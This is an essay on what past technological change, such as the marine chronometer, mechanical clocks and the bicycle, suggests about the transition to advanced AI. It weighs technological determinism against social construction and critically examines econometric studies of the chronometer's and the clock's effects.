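# What past technological change can tell us about the transition to advanced AI

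## What does it mean to say that technology drives social change?

Historians, sociologists and economists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much new technology shapes society. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The main opposing view, called the social construction of technology, is that groups with different interests decide what a technology becomes and what people use it for. The dispute matters for forecasts of advanced AI because many forecasters reason from earlier cases such as the printing press, electricity and the atomic bomb. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the work, including research, that now requires people.

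According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), academic specialists mostly describe technology as something society shapes, but virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, presents it as at some level out of control.

### Capability, diffusion and social outcome

The statement that a technology changed society combines claims about capability, diffusion and social outcomes, which each need separate evidence. Capability is what a technology can do when it works, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion is its spread through firms, households, armies and states. A social outcome is a change in how people live, work, govern themselves or share wealth. A working prototype establishes capability and a count of machines in use establishes diffusion, but establishing a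 social outcome requires figures on something like wages, working hours or voting.

A technical capability can exist for a very long time without being put to regular use or changing society. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow sphere that spun when steam escaped from its bent pipes. This showed that steam could produce motion, but some sixteen centuries passed before anyone put steam engines to regular work, and Hero's device did not change the Roman economy. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner described such a machine as an expensive toy, far from an engine that produces power economically. Hero's capability was narrow, and a claim about what a machine can do means little unless it specifies how well and at what cost.

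### Marx and Heilbroner on determinism

The most quoted statement of determinism comes from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*, his 1847 attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that when people acquire new productive forces, they change how they produce, which changes how they earn their living and therefore all their social relations. His example was cloth. Spinners and weavers had until recently belonged to the same peasant families, but machinery separated them so thoroughly that the spinner could live in England and the weaver in the East Indies.

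Scholars still dispute whether this remark makes Marx a determinist. In the same passage, he insists that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen. Later in the chapter, he calls the revolutionary class the greatest productive power, which extends "productive forces" well beyond machinery.

Heilbroner took the remark at face value and split it into two claims. The first is that inventions come in a fixed order, so every society that develops its technology must follow the same path. The second is that a society's technology determines its social form. He examined only the economic order, leaving aside war, political attitudes and daily life.

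Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for the claim about order. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Most advances are small steps from what already exists, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also suggested that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be capable of twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. He attributed this order to constraints on what a society can build. It needs the relevant knowledge, but also the ability to make the parts. A steam engine requires large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting piston to cylinder even in the eighteenth century. Other industries must then be able to adapt their own products and processes to the new machine, which requires specialised trades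 and a large stock of capital.

Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of whether technologies develop in a fixed order, and claimed only that the idea was plausible. That seems about right. A fixed order would produce simultaneous inventions, but so would several inventors responding to the same demand, and almost any sequence looks orderly in retrospect. The argument from constraints is stronger, but it shows only that some steps must precede others, not which of several possible next steps a society will take. Heilbroner himself gave an example. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England, but the system failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

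Heilbroner was confident that technology shapes one part of social form, the organisation of work. The hand-mill, by which he meant late medieval technology in general, required craftsmen who could work at home and at varying hours. The steam-mill required semi-skilled or unskilled operatives who worked in a factory on the machinery's timetable, under a manager instead of a master. He was less confident that technology determines ownership, since the Soviet Union had a technical base like that of old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

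Machines can get too much credit even for changes in the workplace. Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who complained that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japan had women office workers with practically no help from typewriters. Engineers also design equipment around the schooling and wages of the workers they expect to find, so machines reflect social relations as well as shaping them. Heilbroner therefore settled for what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism", the view that technology strongly shapes the productive side of society but leaves its politics largely undetermined. He also limited the thesis to a particular period, arguing that technology looks most like an outside force in societies bent on raising production or cutting costs, above all the West since 1700, while the means of controlling it are still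 rudimentary. If he is right, technology's influence depends partly on institutions, and stronger public control would weaken it.

The claim that inventions arrive in a fixed order and the claim that machines determine social form are independent, and they lead to different advice. A society that cannot choose which machines arrive may still choose how to use them. But if machines determine social form and the order of invention is not fixed, a society has to choose before anyone builds the machine. Much public argument about AI mixes the two claims. The US senator Bernie Sanders, for example, is a determinist about AI's arrival but not about its consequences. In an October 2025 video that Technology and Society treats as plainly determinist, he spoke of AI's transformative impact as something everybody agrees is coming. Yet he also argued that a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and higher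 taxes on the wealthy, could change who benefits.

Most historians of technology are more sceptical than Heilbroner. According to the publisher's summary of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), a collection of thirteen essays that reprints Heilbroner's, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally conclude that technologies are social products, open to democratic control. One contributor, Bruce Bimber, wanted to retire the word "determinism". According to a blog review of the collection, he argued that the word should apply only to a law-like link from technological causes to social effects, and that a theory of history built on such laws would be implausible. Determinism in this strict sense is easy to refute, but refuting it does not rule out the weaker claim that a machine makes some outcomes much more likely than others, which is the claim that matters for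 forecasting.

### The social construction of the bicycle

The best-known case against technological determinism is the bicycle. The method in Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) begins by identifying the "relevant social groups", each of which shares one understanding of an artefact. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary, meant sport to the "young men of means and nerve" who rode it. Women were not supposed to ride it, and rode tricycles instead. Other people hated it, and threw stones at riders or thrust sticks into the wheels. A later summary of the method, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, describes the Ordinary as an "Unsafe machine" to women and a "Macho machine" to its young riders, and so as, in effect, several artefacts where an engineer would see one.

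Each group had its own problems with the machine, and each problem had several proposed solutions, some of which conflicted. Racing men wanted speed, while others wanted safety. Histories usually date the safety bicycle to 1884, but Pinch and Bijker treat its invention as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898. It began with a jumble of two- and three-wheeled designs, including an ugly low-wheeled machine called Lawson's Bicyclette. By the end, everyone understood "safety bicycle" to mean one with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

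John Dunlop and his allies promoted the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not consider vibration a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public found it comical. When riders fitted it to racing bicycles, the crowd laughed until the new machines outpaced every rival. Before long, no serious racer would use anything else. The tyre won over the cyclists and the public because it made bicycles faster, a benefit its promoters had not set out to provide.

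A determinist can accept every fact in this account and still object that air tyres really were faster, and that this physical advantage settled the matter once people raced on them. Pinch and Bijker reply that people did not have to judge bicycles by speed, or measure speed on a track that little resembled a road. Both points seem sound, because air tyres won races on physical performance, but social groups had made racing the test. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, state the general principle that technical requirements leave room for more than one design, so whatever design emerges could have been different. They also object that the approach focuses on the choices of groups and largely leaves out the social structures within which those groups act.

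A more important limit here is that the bicycle study explains how society shaped the bicycle without measuring how the bicycle then changed society. Pinch and Bijker left the link between an artefact and its wider political setting to a later stage of research. Their case therefore weakens the claim that inventions follow a fixed course, but it has almost no bearing on the claim that technology shapes the form of society.

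### General-purpose technologies

A bicycle also has one main use, whereas the technologies people compare with AI usually have many. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology by three features: many sectors of the economy use it, it keeps improving, and it makes invention in those sectors more productive. The last feature works in both directions. A better electric motor makes it more worthwhile to design new machine tools, and the new tools increase the reward for improving the motor. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet as examples. It also lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, which are ways of organising work and knowledge rather than machines.

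This definition describes a pattern of diffusion and further invention, without specifying who gains or who governs. A general-purpose technology also tends to need complementary investment in new buildings, skills, rules and organisation before it brings much benefit, and societies differ in how readily they make that investment. This makes its effects harder to measure. If nearly every place eventually uses the technology, and the results take decades to appear, few places without it remain for comparison.

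### How researchers estimate an effect

To know what effect a technology had, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can't observe that directly, so they look for natural experiments, historical situations in which some places were exposed to a change and similar places were not.

The commonest method is difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten towns acquired steam-mills in 1800 and ten similar towns did not. Between 1790 and 1820 the share of adults working for wages rose from 20 to 35 per cent in the mill towns and from 18 to 26 per cent in the others. Looking only at the mill towns, one would credit the mills with 15 percentage points. But wage work was spreading anyway, and the other towns indicate by how much. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

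(35 − 20) − (26 − 18) = 7 percentage points.

The calculation is simple, but it assumes that without mills, the mill towns would have changed by the same 8 points as the others. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before 1800. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that it held afterward. The method also fails if the mills affected the comparison towns, for example by ruining their hand-spinners with cheap yarn. Finally, the subtraction removes any effect that the mills had equally on every town, so a technology that transformed a whole country at once could show an effect of zero.

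Another problem arises when mill owners chose towns that were going to grow anyway. Researchers can get around this with an instrumental variable, which is an outside cause that made adoption more likely and had no other connection with the outcome. Nearness to coal might be one. Suppose that 60 per cent of towns near coal got a mill, compared with 20 per cent of towns far from it, and that wage work grew by 4 points more in the towns near coal. Being near coal raised the chance of a mill by 0.4, so the implied effect of a mill on wage work is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points.

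That figure is only as reliable as the assumption that coal affected wage work only through mills. The assumption is false here, because coal also creates wage jobs in mining. Data alone cannot rule out such other effects, so a researcher has to argue from knowledge of the period that there were none. Even a valid instrument shows the effect only in places that adopted the technology because of it, which here means the towns that would not have had a mill if coal had been far away.

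Both methods can show that a machine changed something, and roughly how much, in the places and years studied, but not what the same machine would have done under other laws or owners. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If mills raised wages in half the towns and lowered them in the rest, the estimated average effect could be close to zero. Researchers testing determinism therefore have to estimate the effect separately in different kinds of society and compare the results.

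### Two societies with the same machine

Stephen Barley attempted a small-scale comparison of this kind in the 1980s, when two Massachusetts hospitals introduced the same type of CT scanner, which uses X-rays and a computer to produce images of the inside of the body. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) summarise his findings in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*. The hospital he called Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew the scanner. When five inexperienced radiologists joined the rota in the fourth week, the technologists ended up discreetly teaching these doctors. The doctors grew hostile and retreated to their office, and the technologists took over many of the decisions about scanning. At the other hospital, Urban, the doctors had the expertise. They gave orders, usually without reasons,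 and kept more of their traditional authority throughout the 37 weeks of observation. Researchers widely cite the study as proof that the same machine can produce different social orders.

Barley's conclusion that the same technology led to different outcomes in two hospitals may not hold. In *Same technology, different outcome?*, Hunter (2010) reanalysed his data, transforming the outcome differently, fitting a curve instead of a straight line, and assuming fewer breaks between phases. This analysis found no difference in the rate at which the two departments handed decisions to technologists. With only two hospitals, the conclusion depends heavily on such statistical choices, although a new regression does not change the evidence of hostility at Suburban and order-giving at Urban. Hunter sensibly advises researchers to state what would count as a different outcome before they look at the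 results.

Comparing whole societies can also test these views. If capability determined outcomes, two societies that adopted the same machine should become more alike in the areas it affects, even if their laws and customs differed at the start. The changes should come later where adoption came later, and should not appear where the machine was never adopted. Convergence alone would not be conclusive, because rivalry between states or firms can also make societies more alike. If social groups and institutions determined outcomes, the machine's effects should vary with them in size and sometimes in direction. If soft determinism is right, some outcomes should converge while others vary. For example, Soviet and American factories should have come to need similar skills and similar supervisors, but their ownership could still differ.

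## What did measuring longitude at sea change?

The marine chronometer is a clock that keeps time accurately enough on a moving ship for sailors to work out the ship's east-west position. It is a useful test of whether a new capability changes societies because it did a single job and helped much more in some parts of the ocean than in others. Economists can compare coasts that gained a lot from it with coasts that gained little.

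### Finding longitude from time

Sailors had known since the fifteenth century how to find latitude, their distance north or south of the equator, from the height of the noon sun or the Pole Star. Longitude is harder because the same sun and stars pass over every place on a given latitude, only at different times. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if noon on the ship comes three hours after noon at Greenwich, the ship is 45 degrees west of Greenwich. The sun gives the local time, but the time at Greenwich is hard to know at sea. An error of four minutes in Greenwich time puts the calculated position off by one degree, or 60 nautical miles at the equator.

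Until the 1750s navigators relied on dead reckoning. They measured speed by throwing a log overboard on a line, read direction from a compass, timed each leg with a sand-glass and added up the legs to estimate their position. Errors accumulated along the way. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar (2021), in *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*, note that a compass six degrees out puts a ship one mile off course after ten miles, which implies about a hundred miles after a thousand. Captains therefore sailed to the latitude of their destination and followed it east or west to reach it. This kept ships off the most direct routes and concentrated them in a few lanes where pirates could wait for them. A captain unsure of his longitude also had to guess which way to turn. In 1741 the British commodore George Anson reached the latitude of the island of Juan Fernández and turned the wrong way. By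 the time he found the island, half his flagship's crew had died of scurvy.

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. The American Institute of Physics's *Book spotlight* (2025) equates this to more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages. Parliament acted partly because a British fleet had run onto the Isles of Scilly in 1707, killing some 2,000 people. A clock for finding longitude might not have saved the fleet. Kelly and colleagues point out that the navigators had ignored a compass error of ten degrees and had charts that placed the islands nine miles too far north.

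The full reward required a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. For a clock on a six-week voyage, this means:

0.5 degrees × 4 minutes per degree = 2 minutes = 120 seconds

120 seconds ÷ 42 days ≈ 2.9 seconds a day.

A clock could gain or lose more than that if it did so steadily, since the navigator could correct for a known daily rate. But temperature changes altered the rate of ordinary watches, and a ship's motion made pendulum clocks unusable.

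The alternative was to use the moon as a clock. The moon moves against the stars by about its own width every hour, so its distance from a given star indicates the time at Greenwich. The navigator measured the angle between the moon and the star, corrected it for the bending of light in the atmosphere and for his own position on the globe, and looked it up in a table of predicted angles. In an example from Kelly and colleagues, a corrected angle of 67°13′3″ between the moon and the star Antares on 27 July 1809 meant it was 18 minutes and 39 seconds past midnight at Greenwich. If the ship's local time was four hours earlier, it was at 60 degrees west.

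This method, called lunar distances, became workable in the 1750s, when the German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced tables of the moon's position that were good enough to give longitude to about one degree. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the measured angle produced an error of almost half a degree in longitude. *Solving the longitude puzzle*, by the economists Miotto and Pascali (2025), reports that the calculation at first took expert seamen four hours. The method was also useless under cloud. A chronometer set to Greenwich time needed far less arithmetic and only a usable view of the sun. Miotto and Pascali found 69 early chronometer readings logged with the weather, and navigators took 60 per cent of them under cloud or thick haze.

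### Harrison, the Board and the workshops

Historians have revised most of the popular account that the clockmaker John Harrison solved the longitude problem alone while the Board of Longitude, the official body that judged proposals, stood in his way. That account owes much to Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995). *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) reports that repairs to Harrison's first sea clock in 2008–09 revealed the work of several other skilled craftsmen. The Board held its first recorded meeting, in 1737, because of that clock, and supported Harrison until the 1760s.

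Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch completed in 1759 and now called H4, easily met the standard. According to the Linda Hall Library, it lost five seconds on an 80-day voyage to Jamaica in 1761. The Board asked for a second Atlantic trial, held in 1764. The 1810 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica gives an error of 43 seconds for a later trial, about a third of what the Act allowed. The Board then paid half the reward and withheld the rest until other makers could produce watches as good. Harrison resented this, but the condition was reasonable, because a watch that only one man could make would not have helped many ships.

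The Board also rewarded the astronomers, paying £3,000 to Mayer's widow and £300 to the mathematician Leonhard Euler. Navigators treated the methods as complementary. On James Cook's expeditions, Schaffer writes, they used dead reckoning from day to day, fixed their position with the watch every few weeks, and periodically used the moon to reset the watch. Meanwhile, the French clockmaker Pierre Le Roy was designing his own chronometer from first principles. These parallel efforts fit Heilbroner's point about simultaneous inventions, but the large rewards that several countries offered would explain them just as well.

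Turning H4 into a product took another half-century. The London makers John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw improved the design, which by about 1810 had reached a form that changed little afterwards. *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes their long and bitter dispute over the credit, which drew in both the Board and Parliament.

Chronometers were still expensive. Around 1790 one cost £65 to £105, and even the cheapest was two and a half years' wages for a seaman earning the 1770s rate of ten shillings a week. *'A Place for Managing Government Chronometers'* (Ishibashi, 2013) shows how the navy widened the market. From 1822 the Royal Observatory at Greenwich ran annual trials, and the Admiralty paid up to £300 for the best entry. At least 82 makers had competed by 1835, whereas the navy's stock in 1821 had come from only nine. Arnold's firm raised its output from about 12 chronometers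 a year in the 1820s to 60 in the 1830s, at more competitive prices. The prizes also encouraged cheating. In 1833 the Admiralty disqualified a prizewinner after the Astronomer Royal found another maker's name inside the winning chronometer.

### From the first watch to ordinary ships

The adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place, differed greatly between fleets. The East India Company, which ran Britain's trade with Asia, adopted chronometers ahead of other fleets. In 1780 none of its ships carried one, and its officers took 52 per cent of their longitudes from the moon and the rest by dead reckoning. By 1792 chronometers supplied more than 82 per cent. A Company captain could expect to make £5,000 to £10,000 from his personal cargo allowance, so he could easily afford a chronometer, and even the three needed to tell which one had gone wrong.

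The Royal Navy was slower to adopt chronometers. In 1802, more than forty years after H4, only 7 per cent of British warships had one. According to Ishibashi, fewer than 20 naval voyages a year used official chronometers until 1815, but more than 100 did in 1831. The Admiralty paid for this expansion while total naval spending was about a quarter of its wartime level. Its stock of chronometers rose from 90 or 140 in 1821 (Ishibashi gives both figures) to 356 in 1835.

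Historians disagree about when chronometers spread to merchant ships. Miotto and Pascali put mass adoption in the 1830s and its completion in the 1840s, whereas Kelly and colleagues find that few merchant ships used chronometers before the middle of the century. On either account, chronometers took at least seventy years to come into wide use on merchant ships.

Price was only part of the reason. HMS *Beagle* left on its voyage round the world in 1831 with 22 chronometers and an instrument-maker to look after them. By the end, 11 were still working on board, and the crew had left another four with a surveying party. *Times of the Trade* (Fitzgerald, 2019) shows that American captains relied on a network of craftsmen ashore to clean, repair and check the instruments. Navigators also needed training, and many saw no urgent reason to change. Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) stresses that expert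 mariners continued to trust dead reckoning after the new methods appeared.

### The effect on voyages

Miotto and Pascali measured the effect at sea using 287,114 daily entries from ships' logbooks, written between 1750 and 1855 by officers of the East India Company and the British, French, Spanish and Dutch navies. The entries don't record which ships carried a chronometer, so Miotto and Pascali looked for the places where one should have mattered. A navigator could find his longitude from the moon under a clear sky, or from landmarks near land. A chronometer should therefore have helped mainly in open sea under cloud, and mainly after 1800.

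On the open sea, ships' speed rose about 20 per cent more in cloudy regions than in clear or hazy ones. Part of that difference came from ships moving to faster routes, and the difference fell to about 6 per cent when Miotto and Pascali compared each one-degree square of ocean only with itself. They then subtracted the equivalent change in coastal waters, which raised the estimate to roughly 40 to 50 per cent. The 6 per cent figure seems safer. The larger one is hard to trust because only about 3,300 of the 228,000 usable entries are coastal, and much of the estimate comes from an apparent slowing of ships in cloudy coastal waters, which the chronometer does not explain.

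The evidence on routes is more convincing. Before 1800, ships in the database crossed a clear square of open sea 2.6 times a decade and a cloudy one 1.3 times, and in the next five decades that gap shrank by about half. Nearly all the extra cloudy crossings came from ships that were not following a line of latitude. One would expect this if captains no longer had to follow a line of latitude to find their destination, and better sails or hulls would not produce the same pattern.

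However, the gain in speed appears in the first decade of the century, when very few warships had a chronometer, so something else probably contributed to it. Kelly and colleagues document several candidates in their study of safety. Between the mid-1780s and the mid-1820s, when most merchant captains had no chronometer, the share of British voyages ending in shipwreck fell from 2.4 to 1.1 per cent on the route to the United States and from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent on routes to the West Indies and Africa. Kelly and colleagues attribute the fall to copper-covered hulls, iron reinforcement, lighthouses, simpler navigation manuals and above all better charts, since most ships sank near the coast.

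But good charts depended on accurate longitudes. A surveyor with a chronometer or lunar tables could improve the navigation of thousands of captains who had neither. Counting the instruments on ships therefore understates how far the ability to measure longitude had spread.

### The effect on cities and colonies

To estimate the effects on land, Miotto and Pascali first built a model of sailing routes. They divided the oceans into one-degree squares and calculated how long a typical ship would take to sail from each square to its neighbours in the prevailing winds. For ships using the lunar method, they added a penalty for cloud, which roughly doubled the time under a fully overcast sky. They then found the fastest round trip between Britain and every coast outside Europe. The average trip in May took 256 days with the lunar method and 187 with the chronometer. Travel times fell much more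 on cloudy routes, such as those to south-east India and Ceylon, than on the route to western India, where skies are mostly clear. The predictions closely matched the voyage times that Miotto and Pascali derived from *Lloyd's List*, a London shipping newspaper.

They then compared the growth of cities on coasts that gained more from the chronometer with growth on coasts that gained less. A 1 per cent shorter round trip was associated with about 1.7 per cent more coastal urban population in 1850 and 4.7 per cent more in 1900. They found no effect inland, and the results held when they left out each continent in turn. They calculated that the chronometer could account for about a fifth of all urban growth outside Europe in the nineteenth century.

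The estimate for 1900 is much stronger than the one for 1850. If the chronometer had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate as large as the 1850 one more than 5 per cent of the time. The 1850 estimate also counts only towns of more than 25,000 people. With towns of over 5,000 included, it falls to 1.1 per cent and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Miotto and Pascali's calculation that the chronometer explains 40 per cent of urban growth between 1750 and 1850 deserves little weight because it relies on the 1850 estimate.

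The city data are poor, as the paper acknowledges. One dataset has enough observations only every fifty years, so only 1750 and 1800 can be used to check whether the two kinds of coast were growing similarly before chronometers spread. The other has a figure for every decade, but most of these are educated guesses that researchers calculated with formulas. Agreement between the two is therefore only mildly reassuring. Neither dataset shows whether people on the favoured coasts lived better.

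Climate is another possible explanation. The coasts that gained most include the eastern United States, New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, where European settlers could grow familiar crops, and they might have settled there even without chronometers. The main estimates allow for a separate trend on each continent but do not compare coasts with similar climates. The lack of an effect inland is evidence against this explanation, but it is not decisive because settlers arrived by sea and built ports first. In *The marine chronometer*, a summary for general readers, Miotto calls the invention as influential as the steam engine or the spinning jenny. That goes beyond the evidence, since the study did not estimate the effect of either machine.

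Miotto and Pascali consider colonisation the most likely channel. On the coasts of Africa, Asia and Oceania, a 1 per cent shorter trip was associated with a probability of being a British colony in 1822 about 2 percentage points higher. The pattern had weakened by 1885, when most British ships ran on steam. The 1822 figure is better evidence of where Britain expanded than of how much. It cannot be the average effect of the device, because the typical reduction of about 30 per cent would imply a rise of nearly 60 points, but the British share of these coasts rose only from 3 to 21 per cent between 1754 and 1822.

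The most famous example is also a poor one, because Cook did not yet have a chronometer when he charted New Zealand and claimed eastern Australia in 1769–70. He found his longitudes from the moon. Macey, in *The Early History of Chronometers*, nevertheless credits a copy of H4 with helping Cook plot the first charts of New Zealand and Australia, and Miotto and Pascali likewise cite his claims to those lands. The case is stronger for the First Fleet, which carried four chronometers when it took convicts to New South Wales in 1787–88. Its eleven ships arrived within days of one another.

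Miotto and Pascali say all these results apply to a time when colonial powers were already developed enough to exploit the chronometer fully, with improving ships, growing trade and strong states. If they are right, great navigational skill should have had different effects in societies with other resources or aims.

### Pacific voyages without instruments

Pacific islanders crossed the largest ocean without clocks, compasses or written charts. Their ancestors reached Tonga and Samoa nearly 3,000 years ago, and between about AD 1000 and 1300 Polynesians settled Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand. A navigator memorised the points on the horizon where particular stars rose and set, and steered by one after another through the night. When clouds hid the stars, he steered by the direction of the swells. He used birds and clouds to detect land that was still below the horizon. Like European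 captains, he relied on a running estimate of distance and direction for longitude, but he drew on far more information than a log and a compass provided.

Scholars long disputed whether these voyages were deliberate. The historian Andrew Sharp argued in 1956 that navigation without instruments was too inaccurate for planned return voyages of more than about 300 miles, so people must have reached the remote islands by accident. In 1973 Michael Levison, Gerard Ward and John Webb published computer simulations in which drifting canoes had almost no chance of reaching Hawaii, Easter Island or New Zealand. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided a replica canoe about 2,500 miles from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. His voyage showed that the journey was possible, but it couldn't show whether earlier Polynesians made it regularly. Most scholars now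 accept that settlement was deliberate, but they still disagree about how often people sailed back and why the longest voyages later stopped.

Polynesian navigation led to the settlement of empty islands and to exchange between them. In some places it also supported political power, as in Tonga, whose rulers drew tribute from neighbouring islands, although historians dispute how far their authority reached. It did not create a European kind of empire, with a chain of port cities tied to a distant capital. People could therefore cross oceans without measuring longitude, and crossing them need not lead to such an empire. We cannot tell from this case which missing condition mattered most, because the islanders also lacked large populations, metal and canoes with much room for cargo.

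### The Ming voyages

Ming China had the people, metal and cargo space that the islanders lacked. Between 1405 and 1433 the court sent the eunuch admiral Zheng He on seven expeditions through South-East Asia and the Indian Ocean, and the later ones reached East Africa. The first fleet carried more than 27,000 men, while Vasco da Gama sailed from Portugal to India in 1497 with fewer than 200. The Chinese pilots used magnetic compasses and written sailing directions, and measured the height of stars with wooden boards. According to Chinese histories, the largest ships were over 400 feet long, which many specialists consider impossible for a wooden hull. Even at half that length, they would still have been much larger than da Gama's.

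The voyages depended heavily on one patron, the Yongle emperor. He died in 1424 and his successor stopped them. The next emperor sent one last expedition in 1431. Historians disagree about how much the end of the voyages was due to their cost, the threat from the Mongols in the north, and the hostility of civil officials to the eunuchs who ran the fleets. The voyages may also have met their main aim, which was to have foreign rulers acknowledge the emperor.

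Historians also disagree about the purpose of the fleets. Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, presented them as largely peaceful. Geoff Wade has called them an early form of colonialism, pointing to the military force they carried and their capture of a king in Ceylon. Edward Dreyer took a position between the two, arguing that the fleets displayed overwhelming power so that they would rarely have to use it. But none of them describes a programme of overseas settlement like Britain's in Australia.

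The Ming case supports Miotto and Pascali's condition more strongly than the Pacific case does, because the court had the means to continue the voyages and chose not to. However, it stopped only its own fleets. Chinese merchants went on trading in South-East Asia, often illegally, until the court legalised much of the private trade in 1567, so China as a whole did not abandon the sea. The voyages also provide little evidence about longitude itself, because Zheng He followed established trade routes, many of them close to land, where a chronometer would have added little.

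## Did mechanical clocks change how people worked?

Mechanical clocks had struck the hours in European towns for more than four centuries before John Harrison built a chronometer that sailors could use to find longitude at sea. Many historians believe that these public clocks led people to work by the hour, and a few trace modern industry to them. These claims are harder to test than the effect of the chronometer, because public clocks had many uses and the towns that bought them first were already different from other towns.

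### What the public clock added

Mechanical clocks appeared in Europe in the late thirteenth century, usually on a church or town hall tower. They ran on a falling weight. A part called the escapement repeatedly stopped and released the wheels, so that the weight descended in small, regular steps. The early clocks had no dial. They rang a bell every hour, and anyone within earshot could tell the time by counting the strokes.

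Medieval people usually divided daylight into twelve hours in every season, so an hour in London lasted about 83 minutes at midsummer and 39 at midwinter. A mechanical clock runs at the same rate all year, so it is easiest to use with hours of equal length, which astronomers already preferred. Perez Alvarez (2015) argues in *The role of the mechanical clock in medieval science* that the clock probably began as a scientific instrument for driving a model of the universe, and that public clocks later spread equal hours to everyone else.

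Towns had long used bells to open markets, summon councils and announce curfews. In 1335 the king of France allowed Amiens to ring one to mark when workers should start, eat and go home. But each bell had its own meaning and audience, and some towns had so many that they caused confusion. According to *Time for Growth*, an economics working paper (Boerner and Severgnini, 2019), the clock replaced them with one regular signal that people could use for any purpose.

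The historian Jacques Le Goff argued that merchants wanted clocks to measure and control work. Boerner and Severgnini, following the historian Gerhard Dohrn-van Rossum, find no sign of this in the records of the first purchases. Fourteenth-century towns and nobles bought clocks mainly for prestige, and often added moving figures and astronomical displays. Clocks were also fairly cheap. In 1401 the small town of Duisburg paid 10 gulden for its first clock and 60 to renovate the roof of the church tower.

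Mechanical clocks spread before most of the uses that historians now consider important. The economic uses came later, mostly from the fifteenth century. Markets had usually opened at sunrise and closed at noon. With a clock, a town could set shorter hours and admit householders, retailers and wholesalers at different times, which made it harder for dealers to buy up the stock. Councils and schools also began to meet by the clock.

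### Did towns with clocks grow faster?

Boerner and Severgnini tried to measure the economic effect of public clocks by comparing towns that had one by 1450 with towns that did not. The earliest clock in their data is from 1283, at Dunstable in England. Because there are no good figures for urban incomes before 1500, they used population to measure growth between the years 1000 and 1850.

Rich or growing towns might have been more likely to buy clocks, so the two economists used solar eclipses as an instrumental variable. They reasoned that eclipses made people curious about the heavens and so led them to build astronomical instruments, and that people who could build those instruments could build clocks. They looked for places where the paths of at least two eclipses had overlapped within a century, between 800 and 1283. Padua and Perpignan, for example, had eclipses, astronomers and early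 clocks.

The working paper reports that towns that adopted clocks early grew by about 30 percentage points more than other towns between 1500 and 1700, and finds no causal effect before then. The final version, Boerner and Severgnini's *Time for growth*, appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in April 2026. Its abstract omits the 30-point figure and reports a significant increase in population, "especially between 1500 and 1700". One comparison in its online appendix puts the extra growth over those two centuries at 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, or about 25 per cent.

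The appendix also contains evidence against the idea that clocks caused towns to grow. The table below converts its main estimates to percentages, showing how much more each group of towns had grown since the year 1000 than towns without a clock, or without repeated eclipses.

| Year | Towns with an early clock | Towns with repeated eclipses |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 13% | 60% |
| 1300 | 112% | 67% |
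| 1400 | 95% | 60% |
| 1500 | 70% | 97% |
| 1600 | 73% | 105% |
| 1700 | 101% | 99% |
| 1800 | 45% | 60% |

The clock towns gained most of their lead between 1200 and 1300, when hardly any town had a clock. This suggests that growth led towns to buy clocks. The eclipses were supposed to solve this problem, but the eclipse towns were already about 60 per cent ahead by 1200, more than eighty years before the clock at Dunstable, so clocks cannot have caused that early lead. The estimate is imprecise, and it is smaller among towns of more than 5,000 people.

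The eclipse towns' lead also hardly changed between 1500 and 1700. It should have widened if eclipses led to clocks and clocks made towns grow in those two centuries. The claim about timing therefore rests mainly on the simple comparison of towns with and without clocks.

Using eclipses as the instrument also produces effects too large to believe. The main version implies that having a clock made the population about fifteen times as large by 1500 as it would otherwise have been. Most versions also show a significant effect by 1300, which contradicts the working paper's conclusion that there was none that early.

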